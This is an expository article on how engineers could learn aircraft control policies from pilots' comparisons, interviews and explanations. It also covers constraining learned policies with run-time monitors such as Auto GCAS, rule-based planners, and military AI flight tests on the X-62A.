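
Comparisons can include bad flying, which pilots avoid demonstrating. In the chase task, the half-trained policy sometimes flew too low, and it learned not to from the expert's answers. Recordings of competent pilots would have contained few or no such flights.

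The same approach could help engineers set the penalty for landing below the 300 kg fuel reserve, which they couldn't infer from the recorded flights in the invented example. They could ask captains to compare two simulated flights that both start with 1,500 kg of fuel. One takes the detour and lands with 100 kg, while the other flies direct at a 2% risk and lands with 500 kg.

Judges also don't need to be able to fly the aircraft. Merk and colleagues point out that a policy learned from comparisons isn't limited by the judge's flying skill, while one that copies demonstrations may be limited by the demonstrator's. Comparisons can save money too. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* notes that manoeuvres flown by professionals in a sophisticated simulator are expensive.

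The two flights being compared have to be reasonably alike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people struggle to compare flights with different starting conditions or tasks. If one crew met a severe storm with little fuel and another met a weak storm with full tanks, it is hard to say which crew did better.

### What a replay does to a judgement

A replay leaves out much of what a pilot would notice in the cockpit. Merk and colleagues say that their judge could see the shape of the drone's path but not the drone's rotation rates or energy use, and that the camera angle affected the judge's impression. A judge might therefore prefer a graceful manoeuvre that puts too much strain on the aircraft.

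Replays can also bias pilots' judgments by showing how a flight ended. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which pilots rated other pilots' decisions about whether to fly. They tended to be much harsher when the flight had ended in a crash, even though the information available before the flight was the same. This outcome bias could badly distort preference learning. About 98 of every 100 direct flights past the storm would arrive safely with 400 kg more fuel than the detour leaves, so a judge who watched complete replays would usually see the riskier choice turn out better. Engineers could stop the replay before the outcome and give the judge the odds instead.

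The Bradley-Terry model, as used here, also assumes that judges add up the reward over each flight. Suppose one clip starts inside a storm and the pilot immediately turns to leave, while the other starts in clear air and the pilot turns towards the storm. The first clip contains more danger in total, but a captain might well prefer it because the pilot made the better decision. If a program treats that choice as a comparison of total danger, it will learn the wrong reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied whether researchers can get people to give answers that fit such a model more closely.

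Judges may also disagree with each other. If half the captains would burn 150 kg to remove a point of risk and half would burn 600 kg, a detour costing 300 kg per point would split them evenly. A program that pooled their answers could wrongly infer that captains find this choice difficult, even though each of them finds it easy. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing the trees to find where the experts differ. This would show an airline which disagreements it had to settle, but someone would still have to choose which captains to follow.

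### Asking about a decision

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and intend as they work. One of these methods, the critical decision method, is an interview about a real event. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving pilots’ tactical decisions in air combat training*, list its five phases:

1. Choose an incident.
2. Let the pilot describe it freely.
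3. Build a timeline.
4. Identify the decision points, where a different choice could have changed what followed.
5. Ask detailed questions about each one, including "what if" questions.

The interviewer might ask the expert who took the detour what the radar showed, what they expected the storm to do, and what they would have done with only 1,500 kg of fuel. The answers would help separate the pilot's beliefs from their priorities, which flight recordings can't do.

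Aviation researchers have already used interviews of this kind. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents*, Plant and Stanton used them to study how 20 helicopter pilots made decisions. For *Pilot decision making during dual engine failure on take off*, researchers interviewed eight experienced airline pilots and used their answers to make recommendations for a computer assistant.

Mansikka and colleagues taught a shortened version to instructors on the Finnish Air Force's Hawk jet trainers. After each mission, the instructor and the student watched a computer reconstruction and compared it with what the student had believed at the time. The instructor could then judge the student's knowledge as well as the result:

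| Result | Student's knowledge was sound | Student's knowledge was poor |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Good | Lucky |
| Unwanted | Unlucky | Bad |

The table would be just as useful to an engineer choosing demonstrations. Choosing flights by their outcome would keep poor decisions that happened to turn out well and discard good decisions that turned out badly.

Observers attended 41 debriefs before the instructors' training and 56 afterwards. After training, the instructors identified about as many decision points as before, but asked about the student's thinking 2.05 times per decision point, up from 0.95. They still seldom asked what the student had expected to happen next (an average of 0.27 times per debrief, up from none), although an engineer needs to know a pilot's expectations to interpret a decision about risk.

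The students' average performance score rose from 4.04 to 4.16 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the interviews made them better pilots, because the two scores came from successive classes and the analysis treated 774 missions as independent, although only 25 students flew them. The change in the instructors' questions was much clearer.

Interviews also produce errors. Mansikka and colleagues warn that a person with a stable but wrong picture of events is a poor judge of its accuracy, which is why it matters to compare the person's account with the reconstruction. After a storm encounter, investigators may not have an equally complete record for checking the pilot's account.

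### Whether pilots' stated weights match their choices

To find out how a pilot weighs fuel against danger, an engineer can ask how many extra kilograms of fuel the pilot would burn to cut the risk of loss from 2% to 0.5%. Asking for the weights directly is less useful, because a reward function can't use an answer like "safety matters ten times as much as fuel" without specific amounts of each.

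The engineer would check the answer against the pilot's choices. For example, a researcher could repeat the weather exercise by Driskill and colleagues and also ask the pilots to divide 100 points among cloud height, visibility and precipitation. Published studies that make this comparison for pilots are hard to find.

Indirect evidence suggests that what pilots say matters could differ from how they fly. US guidance advises pilots to stay at least 20 nautical miles from severe storms, but in simulated encounters they often pass much closer when the alternative is a long detour. This evidence is indirect because the guidance is an official standard, not a pilot's own account of what matters.

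In the drone experiment, the person who judged the clips had earlier written a reward formula for the same loop, with numerical weights for speed around the circle, staying in the right plane and smooth control. Excluding ties, the clip that scored higher on the formula matched that person's choice only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula missed qualities such as timing and smoothness that people judge as a whole. That is plausible, but the clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and some pairs may have been too similar to choose between reliably. The researchers didn't report how often the judge would choose the same clip when shown a pair again. The designer had also written the formula to train a policy, which isn't quite the same as describing a preference. Still, the result is a good reason to test a pilot's stated weights before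 building them into an aircraft.

### Using explanations as training data

A pilot's explanation can help even if it contains no numbers. If a captain says "I turned because of the storm", engineers can train the program to ignore the seat-belt sign. A program trained only to copy pilots' actions could instead learn to turn when the sign is on.

Hwang and colleagues developed a method that does this automatically. They worked with a robot arm that carried a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A large language model read the instruction and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. The training program then changed the irrelevant numbers at random and penalised any effect on the reward:

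training loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program doesn't delete the numbers, so it can still use one that the language model has wrongly marked as irrelevant.

Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward function scored the better of two paths higher. It was up to 15% more accurate than an earlier method that also used the instructions, and on average it needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to match that method. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the selected paths and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method.

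Demonstrations can also clarify a vague explanation. When the instruction was only "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person might be avoiding. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time in tests with six simple preferences.

In *CIVIL*, people place physical markers on important objects and describe what matters as they demonstrate a task. *InterPReT* (2026) uses ordinary people's driving instructions to determine the structure of a policy before fitting it to their demonstrations. This is meant to reduce the number of demonstrations needed and help the policy cope better with unfamiliar tracks.

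Explanations can also make comparisons more informative. A judge who says "turn later, but stay higher" gives more information than one who only picks flight B. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a program learned faster from comments like these than from choices alone, although the users were simulated.

None of these experiments used pilots' explanations of flight decisions. Applied to pilots, their methods would probably help most with finding out which features matter. If a captain says "I turned because of the storm", engineers can rule out the seat-belt sign as the reason, but they still don't know how much fuel the captain would have burnt to avoid the storm. They could use explanations to shorten the list of features, then use comparisons to estimate the weight of each remaining feature.

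Researchers would also have to check that pilots' explanations matched their real reasons. In Hwang and colleagues' simulations, the instructions came from the same preferences that determined the correct answer. But a captain who turned back partly to avoid running out of duty time might mention only the weather, and the program would then learn to ignore duty time.

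## Setting limits on a learned policy

Engineers can let a copied policy fly freely inside fixed limits and have a simpler system take over when it is about to break one, so they don't have to trust the policy everywhere. A program called a run-time monitor checks for this in flight. It checks only where an action leads, so it works without an explanation of why the policy chose that action. Someone still has to choose the limits and give the aircraft something safe to do when it reaches one.

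### How a run-time monitor works

In the usual design, known as the Simplex architecture, a learned policy flies the aircraft, and a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify stands by. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. A common one repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if the backup took over now.
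2. Compare that path with the limit, such as a minimum height above the ground, plus a margin for error.
3. If the path still clears the limit, let the policy carry on. If the margin is nearly gone, hand control to the backup.
4. Hand control back once the danger has passed.

The prediction matters because an aircraft can be doomed before it breaks any limit. Suppose a drone flies towards a tree at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

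*v*²/(2*a*) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m

If a drone flying toward a tree can stop within 12 m but not within 8 m, a monitor that waits until the drone reaches the limit, in this case contact with the tree, will act too late. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while it can still prevent the collision.

The backup can be much less capable than the policy. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that the simpler design could handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to learned controllers, where the backup must be proven safe over a defined range of conditions but need not match the policy's abilities.

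Engineers can also retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again, since the monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy works. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

If the monitor returns control to the learned policy as soon as the aircraft is back inside the limit, the policy may steer straight out again, and control will flip back and forth. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition. With a cloned policy, the backup should probably return the aircraft to ordinary flight before handing over, because an abrupt pull-up may leave it nose-high and slow, a state that no pilot demonstrated.

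A gentler kind of monitor adjusts the policy's command instead of replacing it. At each moment it finds the safe command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*_policy‖²

If the policy commands 40 degrees of bank and anything above 30 would break a limit, the aircraft banks 30 degrees. Reducing the command this way avoids abrupt switching but usually needs more computing. The second controller that Gahlawat and colleagues place beneath an imitation policy also works without switching. It guarantees a bound on how far gusts and model errors can push the aircraft from the behaviour the policy would produce without them, but this bound doesn't help if the policy has chosen the wrong route.

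### Auto GCAS and the pilots' last second and a half

The best-known monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

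The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article, lists its design priorities in order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low and manoeuvre hard without interruption.
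3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions is the lowest priority of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, partly because intervening at the wrong time can be dangerous. The system does not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could itself cause a collision. It also stays inactive during landings, when the aircraft is meant to approach the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and it can't prevent collisions if it annoys them enough to switch it off.

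Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified needless warnings as their main limitation. Pilots quickly learned to ignore these warnings. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore had to find out how late a recovery must start for an alert pilot not to consider it needless.

In a 1995 study, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to start an aggressive recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. After each run, the pilots rated their timing and anxiety, which helped to identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than they intended. The researchers measured each threshold as the time left until the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. From the results, they set a criterion that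 a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that earlier efforts used height above the ground instead of time. Height is a poor measure because 1,000 feet may be ample in a shallow descent but far too little in a steep dive. In the 2016 incident, the jet lost more than 900 feet a second on average, and at that rate it would have descended about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

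Pilots' judgement thus set the earliest point at which the system could act, and the physics of the aircraft set the latest. The margin between them has to cover any errors in the map, the position or the predicted path. Ordinary recordings rarely show pilots near the limit, but the study avoided this problem by having pilots demonstrate the limit repeatedly under conditions that the researchers chose.

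Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training, and two arrows on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. The researchers warn that the arrows might lead pilots to fly closer to the ground, and that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

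Shapiro reports that testing included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and that the system had made four saves by May 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 saves and 13 pilots, a difference that may only reflect when each page was last updated. Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but that judgement is hard to dispute in the case of the unconscious student.

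The record supports monitors for limits like this one, where the danger is easy to define and one manoeuvre nearly always helps. It provides much less evidence about a limit on how close to fly to a storm, since nobody has a precise map of where a storm will be.

### False alarms and collisions the monitor causes

Even a low rate of false alarms can be high compared with the rate of accidents. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a version of the system for light aircraft, with a goal of no more than one needless recovery per 1,000 flight hours when cruising over mountains. American general aviation has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, from all causes. A system that only just met the goal could therefore make about 100 needless recoveries for every fatal accident.

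LeClair and colleagues distinguish these recoveries, which come too early but for predictable reasons, from erroneous ones caused by something like a mistake in the terrain map. An erroneous recovery can steer a safe aircraft into danger. They measure the overall effect with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions outside its design + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without it

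Suppose a million flights without the system would produce 100 collisions. With the system, 10 still happen because it wasn't designed to prevent them, 2 happen because the recovery fails, and the system causes 3 new ones. The risk ratio is 15/100, or 0.15, a large improvement.

A monitor that is good enough for careless pilots may not be good enough for a safer learned policy. Suppose the policy would have only 2 collisions in a million flights without the monitor. If the monitor still causes 3, the ratio is at least 1.5, and the aircraft would be safer without it.

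The team's test aircraft flew 53 times using NASA software, for a total of 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours are far too few to measure a risk of one in 100,000 hours, so LeClair and colleagues also call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

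Letting the two controllers communicate is another way to reduce needless takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design in which the safe controller passes limited information to the learned one. The paper extends this cooperation to the systems that interpret the sensors. However, communication removes some of the separation that makes a simple monitor easy to verify.

### Learning limits from what pilots never do

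Engineers can write down a limit such as a fuel reserve, but pilots also follow many limits that are not in any manual. Engineers can try to recover these from demonstrations, using a method called constraint inference. The crudest version treats everything the pilots never did as forbidden. A better version treats an action as forbidden only if the pilots had a reason to take it and still didn't.

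Suppose engineers already have a reward function and use it in the maximum-entropy model, which predicts how often pilots would make each possible flight if nothing were forbidden. Let *p* be the share of predicted flights that enter some region, such as the airspace within 10 miles of a storm. If *N* recorded flights all stayed out, then forbidding the region makes the recordings more probable by a factor of

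1/(1 − *p*)^*N*

If the model predicts that 30% of flights would cut through the region, and none of 20 recorded flights did, then ruling out the region makes those flights about 1,250 times more likely under the model, which is strong evidence of a limit. If the model predicts only 1%, the factor is 1.2, and the pilots' absence from the region is almost no evidence. The program adds the limit with the largest factor, recalculates, and stops when no further limit would make the recorded flights much more likely.

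The crude version is too strict when pilots stayed out of a situation only because they had no need to enter it. In the invented recordings, no aircraft landed with less than 1,600 kg of fuel, so a program could treat doing so as forbidden. An aircraft that set out with 1,500 kg would then have no way to follow the rule.

The better version would probably avoid this mistake, because its model would predict few flights that burnt more fuel than the detour. But it would not find the real reserve of 300 kg either, because the pilots on the recorded flights had no reason to go near it. This version also depends on a correct reward function. If the engineers leave out turbulence, the model will predict too many flights through rough air, and the program will wrongly infer that pilots are forbidden to fly through it, when they only prefer to avoid it.

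Both versions are too lax when pilots were lucky. If flying direct past the storm carries a 2% risk of a loss, a few dozen crews could easily do it without one, and their recordings would then make the direct route look permitted. Even 3,000 flights without a loss are only good evidence that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. When a single flight is enough to show that something is allowed, the boldest pilot in the data sets the limit for everyone.

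Softer versions tolerate a few violations, so that one reckless flight doesn't remove a limit. But someone has to choose how many violations to tolerate, because that number can't be determined from the recordings.

### Rules from accident reports

Reports of flights that went wrong can supply some of the dangerous examples that recordings of safe flights lack. *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence* (Patrikar, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the two sources to learn rules for runways. It takes safe examples from recordings of routine traffic at American airports and dangerous ones from official reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle was on a runway when it should not have been.

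A large language model, GPT-4o, turns each report into short logical statements from a fixed list, such as "this aircraft is landing on that runway" or "these two runways cross". The traffic recordings are converted into the same kind of statement using simple boundaries drawn on the airport map. An inductive logic programming system then searches these examples for general rules that separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones. Such a rule might be that two aircraft are in danger if one is taking off from a runway that the other is crossing.

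People can read and correct rules like this, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the rules can contain only what is on Patrikar's list, which covers where aircraft are and how the runways relate to each other, but leaves out visibility, speed and what the controller had cleared each crew to do. The thesis demonstrates the system on a January 2023 runway incursion at New York's JFK airport, in which the system identified a broken rule. One case can't show how many dangers the rules would miss or how many false alarms they would raise.

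Patrikar also added written rules to a policy copied from pilots. The demonstrations came from 111 days of aircraft tracks at Pittsburgh-Butler, an airport without a control tower. Pilots there are supposed to land by flying a rectangular pattern around the runway, but each flies it a little differently. The computer searches through possible sequences of moves and scores each move roughly as follows:

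score = expected value + *c*₁ × copied policy's preference + *c*₂ × how well the path follows the pattern

The numbers *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the balance. In a simple simulation without wind, the combination reached its goal more often and followed the pattern better than the copied policies alone. Take-offs almost always succeeded, but landings were harder. The rule here only makes some paths more attractive, so the aircraft can still break it. A breakable rule suits a landing pattern, which pilots adapt to circumstances, better than it would suit a fuel reserve.

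### One learned node in a hand-written tree

Engineers can also limit a policy by giving it only one job. Many simulated aircraft run on a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that the computer checks repeatedly in order of priority. For instance, if a collision threatens, the avoidance branch takes control, whatever the lower-priority branches were doing.

The simulated fighter that Dantas and colleagues used runs on such a tree, with one learned node among fixed branches such as return to base. The learned node manoeuvres the aircraft during an engagement by choosing a heading and a speed for the simulator's flight model to follow. It holds each choice for about five seconds. The node learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but a cloned policy could take its place in the tree.

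The researchers say that replacing only one node kept the system open to inspection. However, each training run ended as soon as a higher-priority branch took over, so the policy never had to resume control. The experiments also took place in simulation at a constant altitude, against opponents that did not adapt, and pilots judged the results from recordings. The experiments show that the arrangement can work, but not how well the fixed branches would protect a real aircraft.

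A tree like this protects only against dangers that someone has written a branch for. For example, if the return-to-base branch checks the fuel but not the weather at the base, it will send the aircraft home even if there is a storm there.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Engineers can have the computer estimate how far the current state is from the demonstrated range and rely less on the policy as the distance grows, so they don't need to list every danger. One way to estimate this is to measure the distance to the nearest training examples. Another is to train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

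Checking for disagreement between networks could easily miss the low-fuel failure. Five networks trained on flights with ample fuel may all have learned to take the detour, and would then agree on it with 1,500 kg aboard. Checking whether the fuel is lower than in any recording would catch this case. But checking each quantity separately would not flag an aircraft whose fuel level and weather had each appeared in the recordings, though never together.

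The opposite mistake is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe. Patrikar notes that methods based on uncertainty tend to do this. A policy that gave up control on its first visit to any new airport would not be much use.

Patrikar and several co-authors developed a compromise called RuleFuser and tested it on cars. A planner based on written rules and a planner that imitates human drivers consider the same set of possible paths. Each path gets a number of votes from each planner:

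total votes = votes from the rules + votes from the imitation planner

The rules always have the same number of votes to share out. The imitation planner has many when the scene resembles its training data and few when it doesn't. Suppose human drivers would usually take path A, while the rules favour path B:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from the rules | 20 | 80 |
| Imitation planner's votes, familiar scene | 900 | 100 |
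| Total, familiar scene | 920 | 180 |
| Imitation planner's votes, unfamiliar scene | 9 | 1 |
| Total, unfamiliar scene | 29 | 81 |

The car takes path A in the familiar scene and path B in the unfamiliar one. The imitation planner's preference is the same in both scenes, but it has less weight in the second.

The researchers trained the system on driving in either Boston, where cars keep right, or Singapore, where they keep left, and tested it in both cities. The table gives the share of three-second plans that would have hit another road user.

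| Trained in | Tested in | Imitation only | Rules only | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.76% | 1.12% | 0.74% |
| Boston | Singapore | 0.59% | 0.36% | 0.34% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.39% | 0.36% | 0.29% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.05% | 1.12% | 0.90% |

RuleFuser had the fewest collisions every time, although twice it beat the better of the other two by only 0.02 percentage points. It also rarely left the road. In Singapore, it did so in 0.01% of plans, compared with 0.45% for the planner trained in Boston. However, RuleFuser's plans were less like those of human drivers.

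The detector was less impressive when the Singapore version of the imitation planner was moved to Boston. The planner's votes fell by only a fifth, compared with about two-thirds when the Boston version was moved to Singapore. The smaller drop is partly reasonable, because driving straight along a lane is much the same in both cities.

These tests were also offline, so the car never had to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested RuleFuser on aircraft. Hard limits would need separate treatment there, because the imitation planner can override the rules if it has enough votes, which is acceptable for a preferred lane but not for a fuel reserve.

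### When the fallback is unsafe

Simple rules are easy to check, but they can make a backup unsafe if they rest on a bad assumption. In RuleFuser's Boston results, the rule-based planner caused more collisions than the imitation planner it was supposed to make safer. It assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed, so it sometimes moved off too slowly and a car hit it from behind.

A sound recovery can also fail because of bad information. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and stays inactive if something it depends on has failed.

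*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a backup controller that nobody has proved safe in advance. The computer accepts a new command only after checking that the aircraft would still have a safe escape maneuver after carrying it out. If the check fails, the aircraft flies the last escape maneuver that passed. In a simulation of several F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model used for the check.

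The low-fuel flight is harder because no standard escape exists. A rule requiring a 300 kg fuel reserve blocks the detour, which would leave only 100 kg, but doesn't specify an alternative. The policy's second choice would be little better than a guess, because the recorded pilots always chose the detour.

The safe choices also run out as the flight goes on. Suppose the aircraft has already started the detour, the only other airport is the one it left, and flying back takes as much fuel as flying out. Once the aircraft has used more than half its fuel, it can't get back.

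| Fuel burnt so far | Fuel aboard | Left after turning back | Left after finishing the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 1,100 kg | 700 kg | 100 kg |
| 600 kg | 900 kg | 300 kg | 100 kg |
| 800 kg | 700 kg | none; it cannot get back | 100 kg |

To be useful, the monitor has to predict the fuel on landing for every airport within reach and act while at least one is still acceptable. If it compared only the fuel aboard with the reserve, it would not act until the aircraft had burnt 1,200 kg, and by then it would be too late to turn back.

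Delaying the decision doesn't help much either. Hobbs and colleagues give a circling path as a typical safe fallback for aeroplanes, which can't stop in mid-air. Circling keeps the aircraft away from the ground and the storm, but it uses up fuel.

Limits can also conflict. If a second rule forbids any route with more than a 1% risk of loss, the monitor must block the direct route as well as the detour. Once the aircraft is too far out to turn back, the monitor has to relax one of the two rules, and engineers must decide beforehand which one. Before take-off there is no conflict, because the aircraft can stay on the ground and take on more fuel.

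## What flight-test programmes and regulators take from pilots

Software trained by machine learning has been flying full-size fighters since December 2022. Where the organisations behind these aircraft describe the training, the software learned mainly by trial and error in simulation, and there is little sign that it copied recorded flights. Pilots helped set the objectives and rules, judged how the software flew, and sat in the cockpit ready to take over.

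| Aircraft | How the software was trained | Human role in flight | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, dogfights in 2023 | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Two safety pilots aboard | No takeover needed; winner not disclosed |
| X-62A, intercepts in April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| F-16 of the AIR programme, July 2026 | Not stated | Pilot aboard monitors and can take control | No figures |
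| Gripen E, reported in November 2026 | Simulated flights scored against set objectives | Not stated | No figures |
| Two FQ-44As, October 2026 | Apparently undisclosed | Operator on the ground | First coordinated flight by two of these aircraft |

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. Its dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019 to develop software that pilots could trust with close-range manoeuvring.

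ACE started with a contest in simulators. In August 2020 a program called Falco beat an experienced F-16 instructor 5–0. Its developer, Heron Systems, had trained it by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other programs, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The simulation gave Falco perfect information about both aircraft and spared the instructor the g-forces of the turns. Another entrant, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), switched between several policies, each specialised for one part of a fight.

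In real training, fighter pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other. The simulator left this rule out, and ACE's manager at the time said that both sides broke it routinely. The instructor argued that the rule still makes pilots habitually reluctant to risk a collision, and that Falco exploited this reluctance. Falco's flying was very effective but would have broken the rules of any real training flight. The instructor's flying would also have been a poor demonstration, because a clone trained on it could have learned to ignore the limit.

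In December 2022, four organisations each flew their own software on the X-62A with a safety pilot aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

Ryan Hefron, ACE's later manager, said the software taught itself in billions of simulations rather than learning from hundreds of pilots' accounts of their engagements, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. The simulations at first had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before the live dogfights. A hand-written reward can miss such a limit. Recordings of competent pilots would have reflected it without anyone having to think of it, although a clone trained on them might still have exceeded it outside the demonstrated range.

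In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, in what DARPA (2024) describes as part of the first such tests in the air. The team progressed from defensive manoeuvres to head-on passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials have not said which aircraft won. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the pilots aboard never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

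Twenty-one flights are a small sample. If pilots had to take over from the software on one flight in ten, 21 flights without a takeover would still happen about 11% of the time. The flights also did not test a single, finished policy, because the team made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes during the testing. The record supports the claim that an experienced team can test such software safely with pilots aboard, but it is much weaker evidence of how safe the software would be without them.

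### Rules, and a habit that pilots disliked

The X-62A's software had to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow the rules that human pilots follow in combat training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four developers, gives two of the limits. The jet had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft, and crossing either limit was a reason to stop the exercise.

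Shield AI's software also had to qualify for live flight. It was expected to win more than 90% of engagements when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. Engineers measured how smoothly it moved the controls. It then went through tests in a simulator and on real aircraft hardware before flying under supervision.

In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, explains that the programme took trust to mean achieving the objectives of the dogfight while complying with the safety and ethical norms that pilots learn. He accepted that the software would sometimes fly differently from a person, and said that some of its behaviour had differed from what the testers expected. Under this standard, the software can fly in a way no pilot would, as long as it stays within the norms, whereas a clone is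 normally scored by its resemblance to the pilot.

Written norms didn't cover everything the pilots cared about. During early test flights, the pilots found that Shield AI's software closed in on the other aircraft too aggressively, which made live engagements difficult. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added it to the software's training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety, though it gives no figures.

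The pilots' contribution here resembled informal preference learning. They watched the software fly and objected to something it did, but they also named the rule it should have followed, which a comparison of two flights would not have provided. They could name the rule because the problem was easy to see and depended on two quantities that the aircraft already measured. An objection such as "it should have turned back earlier" would be harder to turn into a rule.

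The programme also studied whether pilots trusted the software. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets fitted with sensors that recorded their physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about that trust. Such readings are a better guide to confidence than to safety, because a relaxed pilot may have good reason to trust the software or may have stopped checking it.

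The X-62A has since been used to test run-time monitors. In flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a monitor completed all 14 of its test points, including some in which a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

### The flights of 2026

In April 2026, software flying the X-62A used live infrared data to steer the jet and intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's Air Force account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights against a T-38 trainer. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, whereas here the software had to work with whatever the sensor could detect.

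Neither account gives the number of attempts behind the 27 intercepts, so the success rate is unknown. They also omit how the software was trained and what the people aboard did. A parallel set of tests covered safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its operators, so human judgement entered at least through the choice of those limits.

Lockheed Martin has described a closer role for pilots in another X-62A project, saying that its work brought Test Pilot School students "directly into the AI development loop" (quoted in The Aviationist, 2026). The phrase could mean anything from choosing objectives to grading flights.

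DARPA's next programme is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, or AIR. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet came from the ordinary fleet, and engineers had fitted it with a kit developed under a related project, VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement does not describe how the agent was trained or report any measured results.

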